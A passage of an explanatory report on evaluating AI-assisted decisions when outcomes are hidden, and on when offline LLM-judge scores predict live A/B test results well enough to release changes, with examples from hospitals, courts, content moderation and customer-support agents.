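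This problem occurs in intensive care. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because tests suggest severe brain damage. The patient then dies whether or not the tests were right. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, explain how such mistakes distort the evaluation of newer tests. If a new test correctly predicts that a patient could wake up, but doctors withdraw treatment because of an older test, the death counts as an error by the new test. A model trained on these records would learn the older test's mistakes.

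Keeping doctors unaware of a new test's result at least prevents its predictions from becoming self-fulfilling. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported taking this precaution.

### Randomising the action or the advice

Reading a removed comment can show whether it broke the rules, but not what would have happened if it had stayed up. A platform could learn that by leaving up a random 1% of the comments that its filter would normally remove. If the filter removes 10,000 a day and 60% are harmful, people would see about 60 more harmful comments a day. The platform could reduce this harm by including only borderline comments, but the results would apply only to those, as in the Facebook threshold study.

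When a person makes the final decision, evaluators can randomise whether that person sees the advice, instead of randomising the decision itself. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release defendants without requiring a cash deposit. In a random half of 1,891 hearings, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score.

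A judge can wrongly release someone who then misses a court date, which the court will see. A judge can also demand cash from someone who would have returned without it, which nobody can see. But because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, both groups contain about the same number of people who would have returned. If judges with the recommendation release more of these people, they must be making fewer hidden errors. So:

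Change in errors = change in people released who missed court − change in people released who returned

Suppose judges release 700 people in 1,000 cases without advice, of whom 100 miss court and 600 return. In 1,000 cases with advice, they release 690, of whom 80 miss court and 610 return. With advice, 20 fewer released people miss court and 10 more return, so the change in errors is −20 − 10, or 30 fewer, even though nobody knows the total number of errors in either group. This calculation works only if showing judges the recommendation affects defendants solely through the judges' decisions.

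In the real trial, the recommendations did not noticeably change the judges' error rate. A hospital could use the same design to find out whether a language model's advice helps doctors decide who needs a scan.

The trial could only give bounds for an algorithm that replaced the judge. As D’Amour explains, the uncertainty comes from people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge did not. They made up 9.4% of the hearings without a recommendation. Each could count for or against the algorithm, so those hearings alone leave a range of about 19 percentage points for the difference in error rates. Using both groups of hearings narrows the range. Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model would lead to worse decisions. (The language model dates from 2024 or earlier, so a current one might do better.)

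### Using differences between reviewers and other measurements

Evaluators can also learn from existing differences between decision-makers without exposing anyone to extra risk. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their version *contraction*. Suppose a platform assigns posts to reviewers at random, and a lenient reviewer leaves up 90% of them while a strict one leaves up 80%. Starting with the posts the lenient reviewer left up, a model removes those it rates most harmful until 80% of the original posts remain. Evaluators can see what happened after every remaining post, so they can compare the model's 80% with the strict reviewer's. They can't use this method to evaluate decisions on posts the lenient reviewer removed. The method also fails if the lenient reviewer tends to get milder posts.

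A separate measurement can reveal outcomes that the system's own records miss. The Nigerian study used on-site physicians and laboratory tests in this way, and a platform could ask a random sample of users what abuse they have seen. Such measurements cost money and have errors. For instance, users may not recognise some abuse, and the sample won't include people who left the platform because of abuse.

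### When nobody should withhold the action

Randomly leaving credible threats online would put people in danger. In intensive care, the only direct way to test a poor prognosis is to continue treatment, which Mertens and colleagues regard as arguably harmful to the patient. The patient could survive in a condition they would never have accepted, and the benefit of the test would go to future patients.

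Experts' estimates can replace some of the missing observations. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients in a coma at one centre. Of these, 620 (26%) regained consciousness and survived to leave hospital. Another 1,431 died after doctors withdrew or may have limited their treatment. With full treatment, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 26%, if none of those 1,431 would have recovered, to 86%, if all of them would have, which is too wide a range to guide anyone.

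The researchers asked 38 experts to review the 1,431 cases, usually in groups of three or four, and estimate each patient's chance of recovery. In 1,228 cases, every expert who reviewed the case put the chance below 10%. If they were right, fewer than 123 of these patients would have been expected to recover. Even if all the other 203 had recovered, the overall rate would have been at most about 40%.

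That upper limit depends on the experts' judgement. In 48% of the cases, they disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was even 1%. The researchers tested them on 30 patients without revealing that these patients had recovered, and every estimate was above 25%. No such test is possible for the patients who died, because nobody knows which of them would have recovered. The experts also knew that these patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment.

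Mertens and colleagues suggest collecting data in countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support. These data would show what happens when treatment continues, although other differences in care make the comparison difficult.

Evaluators can sometimes reach a decision without knowing the hidden outcomes. A forum that would hire another moderator only if at least 30% of comments were harmful can decide against it when the bounds are 4% and 24%. A platform can also compare two filters that would both remove the same 200 comments, because the filters differ only in how they treat the 800 visible comments. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop a more general method. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, it can sometimes identify an algorithm that is more accurate for two groups of people than the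 current one, and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes are.

### Lost skills and self-censorship

Some possible effects are too gradual or widespread to see in any individual case. Clinicians who rely on an assistant may lose skill, and people who worry about a filter may censor themselves and stop writing comments that the rules allow.

In the first Kenyan study, clinicians learned to trigger fewer of AI Consult's warnings, which suggests they gained skill rather than lost it. But the study didn't test whether they would keep these habits without the tool, or whether they had become worse at anything the tool handled for them.

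Elmer and colleagues describe another way judgement could suffer. When patients die after doctors withdraw treatment, their deaths seem to confirm the poor prognosis, so doctors may become too pessimistic without finding out. This is an inference from how people learn, and the study did not measure it. A hospital could measure lost skill directly by randomly giving some clinicians an assistant and testing everyone without it at the start and a year later.

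For self-censorship, the closest measurement comes from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' study of Facebook comments. In the week after a deletion, first-time offenders' activity fell by 4.6 posts and comments, but their violations fell by only 0.12, so Facebook would probably have left nearly all of the missing posts and comments alone. The study can't show whether the users were afraid to write them or were just annoyed and spent less time on Facebook.

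It also can't show whether people whose comments Facebook never deleted were holding back. A trial that randomised communities could show this, but the effect on each person might be tiny. If the average user wrote 9.9 permitted comments a month instead of 10, ten million users would write a million fewer comments a month. With a standard deviation of 20 monthly comments per user, an experiment would need about 630,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, even before allowing for clustering.

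Asking users what they decided not to post is much cheaper. But people may misremember, and those who dislike the filter may be more likely to say it silenced them.

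## When an offline score is enough to release a change

Most changes to a language system will never have their own trial, so developers need to know when a better offline score is enough evidence to release a change. An offline evaluation takes hours, while even an A/B test often takes days or weeks, as Schultzberg (2026) notes in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*.

### Whether changes in the score predict changes in the outcome

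Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, written at the music-streaming company Spotify, argues that developers should check whether shifts in the offline score predicted shifts in the real outcome for past changes of the same kind. The paper calls this predictive relationship *trial-level surrogacy*, a term from medicine, where researchers compare effects on a surrogate measure with effects on the outcome across many trials.

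Developers usually test whether an LLM judge agrees with people about individual outputs, or whether a score ranks whole models in the right order. A score can pass both tests and still be useless for deciding which changes to release. Suppose a company has a support agent, a program that answers customers' questions. Its offline score is the share of stored questions that it answers correctly according to an LLM judge. The outcome is the share of customers who need no further help within a week.

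| Version | Offline score | Customers who need no further help |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak model** | 50% | 40% |
| **Medium model** | 65% | 55% |
| **Strong model** | 80% | 70% |
| **Strong model, prompt A** | 84% | 69% |
| **Strong model, prompt B** | 82% | 71% |
| **Strong model, prompt C** | 78% | 71% |
| **Strong model, prompt D** | 76% | 69% |

The score ranks the three models correctly, but of the two prompts that raised it, one helped customers and the other made things worse. The same is true of the two prompts that lowered it. This could happen even if the judge agreed with human experts about every answer. Prompt A, for example, might produce more correct answers that are so long that customers stop reading. The experts would also mark those answers as correct, so comparing the judge with them would not reveal the problem.

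We can't answer the question with Prentice's condition either, because it concerns the people within one experiment. Schultzberg proves that the condition can hold in every experiment even when we can't tell from the size of the score's change whether the outcome improved.

Some developers treat an LLM judge's agreement with people as only a first step. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a streaming service whose judge agreed well with people about explanations of the service's recommendations. The service still ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members to find out whether the explanations helped. Sessions in which members found something to watch rose by 0.3%.

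### From past experiments to a decision

Schultzberg's method starts with a list of past changes that had both an offline evaluation and an A/B test. For each change, the developers record its effect on the offline score and its effect on the outcome. They must decide which changes to group together before they look at the results.

Both numbers are noisy because an evaluation has a limited number of test cases and an A/B test has a limited number of users. This noise makes the link between them look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's invented example, also about a support agent, the true effects of different changes on the score have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each measured effect has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 1 point. The variance of the measured effects is the sum of the squares of these two figures, so the true effects account for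 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of it. For the outcome, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and each measured effect has a standard error of 0.3 points, so the share is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5.

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other explains. If it is 0.6 for the true effects, the developers will on average observe:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

They could easily abandon a useful score because of this. To avoid that, they can subtract the known noise from the two variances. The covariance, which measures how much the two effects vary together, is about 0.465, and noise doesn't change it as long as the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. The calculation gives 0.465²/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24 before the correction and 0.465²/(4 × 0.09) = 0.6 after it.

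The developers can now predict what a new change will do. In the example, past changes raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points on average, so:

Predicted effect on outcome = 0.05 + (0.465/5) × (measured effect on score − 0.5)

The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. If a new prompt raises the score by 2 points, the predicted effect is 0.19 points and the risk that the prompt makes the outcome worse is about 19%. If it raises the score by 4 points, the risk is about 4%.

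Suppose the company accepts a risk of 10%. It then releases any change that raises the score by at least 2.94 points and rejects any that lowers it by at least 3.02, because the chance that such a change would have helped is at most 10%. It runs an A/B test on every change in between. Under this rule, the company releases 14% of changes and rejects 6% without a test, so one change in five skips the test. That share depends mainly on how well the score predicts the outcome.

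| True squared correlation | Increase needed for release | Released | Rejected | Tested | Released changes that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% | 7.1% |
| **0.6** | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% | 4.9% |
| **0.9** | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% | 3.0% |

The last column is below 10% because most released changes score well above the threshold. That margin shrinks if developers keep adjusting a prompt until its score just passes.

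A more precise evaluation also lowers the release threshold. Halving the standard error from 1 point to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 2.94 points to 2.36, while doubling it to 2 points raises the threshold to 5.18. But even a standard error of 1 point takes about 4,800 questions per version if about 60% of answers are correct and the two versions answer different questions. Using the same questions for both versions usually reduces the number needed.

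The threshold also depends on how often changes help. If the average change lowered the outcome by 0.1 points instead of raising it by 0.05, the company would need an increase of about 4.6 points and release fewer than 4% of changes.

Few teams can expect an offline score as informative as the one in this example. After allowing for noise, a measured change in the score explains 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the variation in true effects on the outcome, nearly as much as the 50% that the company's typical A/B test explains.

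The 10% limit applies to the chance of harm, not its size. A hospital would not accept a 10% risk of more deaths even if a website accepts a 10% risk of fewer sales. The rule also protects only the outcome the developers chose. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports an A/B test of a support agent that raised the share of conversations handled without a human from 63.3% to 80.8%, while average customer satisfaction fell from 4.45 to 4.38. A score that perfectly predicted automation would not have predicted this drop. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that the company's teams roll back about 42% of their experiments to avoid damage to secondary measures such as crash rates, and that no offline evaluation had flagged those problems.

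### When a judge treats two versions differently

An LLM judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if its error rates are the same for the old version and the new one. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers (its *sensitivity*) and rejects 95% of wrong ones (its *specificity*). A true gain of 2 points then appears as 1.7 points. If the judge's errors shrink the effect of every change by the same proportion, the score predicts outcomes as well as it would without those errors.

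A problem arises when the judge is slightly less sensitive to the new version, perhaps because that version phrases correct answers in an unfamiliar way. Schultzberg's example uses a 3-point drop in sensitivity.

| | Old version | New version, judged equally well | New version, judged less sensitively |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers that are really correct** | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| **Judge's sensitivity** | 90% | 90% | 87% |
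| **Answers the judge accepts** | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| **Apparent change** | – | +1.70 points | −0.25 points |

The last column comes from 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%. A real improvement now looks like a slight loss, and more test cases would only make the wrong result more precise. In a similar case with a true gain of 1.6 points, the new version looks worse 58% of the time with 1,000 test cases per version, and would look worse about 99% of the time with 100,000.

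Judges do treat systems differently. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight LLMs answer 620 questions that American physicians had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written them. All eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). This compares judges only with each other, so it doesn't show whose ranking was closer to physicians' views. But a hospital's score could rise simply because it switched to the model that does the judging. Judging with a different model from the same company may not prevent this, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges also favoured related models.

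If people label a sample of answers, developers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the score:

True share correct = (share the judge accepts + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the new version, this gives (0.583 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.87 + 0.95 − 1) = 65%, which is right. If the developers reuse the old version's sensitivity of 0.90, they get 62.7% and still conclude that the new version is slightly worse.

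Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious case with two small models that answered biology questions. For a judge that guesses, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. For one judge, the sum was 1.38 on one model's answers and 1.09 on the other's. Applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one.

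Developers should therefore label answers from both versions, although this takes a lot of work. Detecting a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 87% with 80% power requires about 1,800 correct answers from each version. If the developers know only that the judge's error rates differ by at most 3 points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 points could mean anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2.

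### The headline test

Schultzberg tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that used to test several headlines for the same article on randomly chosen visitors. Excluding tests with faulty randomisation or too few views left 183 headline changes, each from a different test. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

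Both measurements were precise, with true differences accounting for 93% of the variation in measured effects on ratings and 74% of the variation in measured effects on clicks. But the corrected squared correlation between the two effects was 0.023. To keep the risk at 10%, a new headline would have had to score 134 points higher than the old one on a 100-point scale, so under the rule, every change had to go to a live test.

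Releasing no changes is the right result for a score that doesn't predict the outcome, and the measurements were precise enough to rule out noise as the main explanation. The result is weak evidence about LLM judges in general, because the judge rated clarity and the outcome was clicks. A headline that hides the point may attract more clicks for that reason, and a judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. The test also could not show whether the rule releases the right changes, since it released none. The evidence that it releases the right ones comes from simulations.

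Other scores have predicted live results much better. In *A/B Agent* (2026), an LLM graded proposed product strategies before their A/B tests. Its overall grades had a correlation of 0.67 with the results, which means they accounted for about 45% of the variance.

### Support agents at Nubank

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM judges' scores with business outcomes at Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers. Its main example is an agent that answers questions about undelivered bank cards. The judges checked the agent's conversations for five kinds of failure, such as not asking for a full address before sending a new card. The bank then tested ten versions of the agent on real customers and compared them with a basic version that could only search help pages or transfer the customer to a person.

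The two versions with the largest improvements had failure rates 20 to 25 points lower than the basic version's. Satisfaction, based on how likely customers said they were to recommend the service, was 37 points higher. A version whose failure rate hardly improved had almost no gain in satisfaction. The gains are unlikely to come from agents passing difficult customers to human staff, which can raise an agent's satisfaction score, because the share of customers who resolved their problem without human staff also rose by up to 29 points.

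The evidence from Gupta and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that offline evaluations reliably predict results in production. They plot the relation for only ten versions and give no correlation. Even if the correlation were 0.8, its 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95. The team had also used the judges' scores to drop unpromising versions, so nobody knows how customers would have responded to those. Later versions could track deliveries and send new cards, so comparing them with the basic version is closer to ranking whole systems than to predicting the effect of a small change in wording.

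The bank's other agents show why a relation between failure rate and satisfaction found on one product may not apply to another. An agent for overdue loans gained 40 points in satisfaction although its failure rate fell by only 3.5 points. An agent for credit limits cut two kinds of failure by 15 and 11 points but gained only 4.5 points in satisfaction. The judges' criteria differed between agents, so a point on one scale isn't equivalent to a point on another.

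### What the method assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the next change resembles the past ones. Mixing different kinds of change can create a relation between score and outcome that holds for none of them. In the table of support-agent versions, the correlation between the two is 0.97 across all seven versions but zero among the four prompt changes. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the squared correlation was 0.72 for one kind of change, 0.02 for another and 0.27 for both combined. The company wanted at most a 5% risk, but when it applied the release rule based on the combined data to the second kind, 10.6% of the changes it released were harmful.

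The risk calculation also assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Moderate departures from this mattered little in the simulations. But when one change in five came from an unidentified group whose offline scores were more weakly related to true effects, 26% of released changes did harm, although the limit was 10%. The estimated correlation did not reveal the problem because it was nearly right for all the changes taken together.

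The errors in the two measurements must also be unrelated. If developers have a judge score the same conversations that the A/B test measures, an unusually easy batch of customers can raise both numbers. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, a true squared correlation of 0.6 looked like 0.98.

A rule based on few past experiments can be badly wrong. Schultzberg simulated companies that wanted at most 5% of their released changes to do harm. With 100 past experiments, 20% of the companies had a rule that exceeded this limit, compared with 6% of those with 400.

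A long list of experiments may also contain less information than its length suggests. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando to see which quick business measures predicted a slower one. Because a few experiments dominated the results, the full set typically held only as much information as about ten equally informative experiments. True effects accounted for just 10% of the variation in the measured effects on the slower measure. With that much noise, the squared correlation of 0.6 in Schultzberg's example would appear to be about 0.05 (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6).

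Many lists are also incomplete because developers tested only the changes that scored well. Spotify recommends this practice because it avoids wasting live tests on poor ideas, and Nubank did the same. But the noise correction assumes an unfiltered list. In one of Schultzberg's examples, filtering made a squared correlation of 0.6 look like 1. Developers can correct for the filtering if they know exactly how it was done, but they may not know this if someone filtered the changes by informal judgement.

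Finally, the relation between score and outcome can change after the company starts using the rule. Developers may learn to raise the score in ways that don't help anyone, and the company no longer measures outcomes for the changes it releases. Schultzberg simulated a company for which large gains in the score began to harm the outcome. After that, about 31% of the changes it released did harm, three times the limit. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations, while running A/B tests on a random 40% of released changes revealed it in 96%. These audits don't have to delay a release, because the company can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

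### What platforms and hospitals can supply

Large platforms come closest to meeting these conditions. Spotify ran 520 experiments in one year on its mobile home screen alone (InfoQ, 2025). But these were spread across 58 teams, about nine each, and many presumably had nothing to do with a language system. At that rate, a team that used only its own experiments would need about 11 years to collect 100. Combining experiments across teams would be faster but could mix different kinds of change.

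A platform that moderates content has enough users to run experiments but may lack a good outcome to measure. Estimating the prevalence of abuse precisely can take over a million labelled views, and every experiment would need that many in each group. The platform could count user reports or successful appeals instead, but it would then learn only whether its offline score predicts another proxy.

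Hospitals have far too few trials to check whether an offline score predicts how a change will affect patients. Suppose a clinic network tests each change to a diagnostic assistant on 20,000 patients, half with the old version and half with the new. If treatment fails for about 2% of patients, the standard error of the difference in failure rates is 0.2 percentage points. If the true effects of such changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, they account for only a fifth of the variance in the measured effects. One hundred of these trials would take two million patients. Penda Health, the Kenyan network that tested AI Consult, would need five years to run them even if every visit counted, and by then the models tested in the early trials would be obsolete.

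A hospital could collect results on editing time much faster, because every note provides a measurement. It might eventually learn which offline scores predict that a new summariser will save time. It could then release changes based on those scores, but only if it had separate evidence that the changes didn't cause more omissions or worse treatment.

### A procedure for a team with few past trials

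A team that has run few experiments can't calculate the risk of releasing a change, but it can still use offline scores to reduce the number of trials it needs.

1. **Use the score to reject changes, not to approve them.** A wrong rejection usually costs a missed improvement, while a wrong release can harm people. The team should test a few low-scoring changes anyway when they are safe, so that it finds out whether the score rejects good ideas.
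2. **Check the judge on both versions.** People should label answers from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. The judges should come from several developers, and at least one should be unrelated to either version.
3. **Measure how much the output changes.** The team can run both versions on the same stored cases and have people look for differences that could affect a decision. If they find none in 3,000 cases, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, so the change should affect at most about one patient in 1,000. This requires stored cases that resemble future ones and reviewers who notice the differences that matter. A correction to the layout of a summary might pass this test, but a new model almost certainly would not.
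4. **Release without a trial only if the change passes step 3 and is easy to reverse.** Even then, the team should start with a small random group of users and watch for harm. Nubank began each version with 1% of its traffic. A group that small will reveal crashes and obvious failures but not a slight rise in a rare outcome.
5. **Test accumulated changes together.** After several small releases, the team should compare the current version with the one it last tested in a trial. A hospital that changes a prompt 20 times a year might run one such comparison. It won't show which change caused a difference, but it can detect harm that built up in steps too small to notice.
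6. **Keep every pair of results.** The record should include the score, the outcome, their margins of error, the kind of change and the reason for testing it. Hospitals that use the same software could combine their records, after checking that the score predicts outcomes similarly at each of them. Until they have at least 100 comparable changes, they should continue to test any change that could affect treatment.
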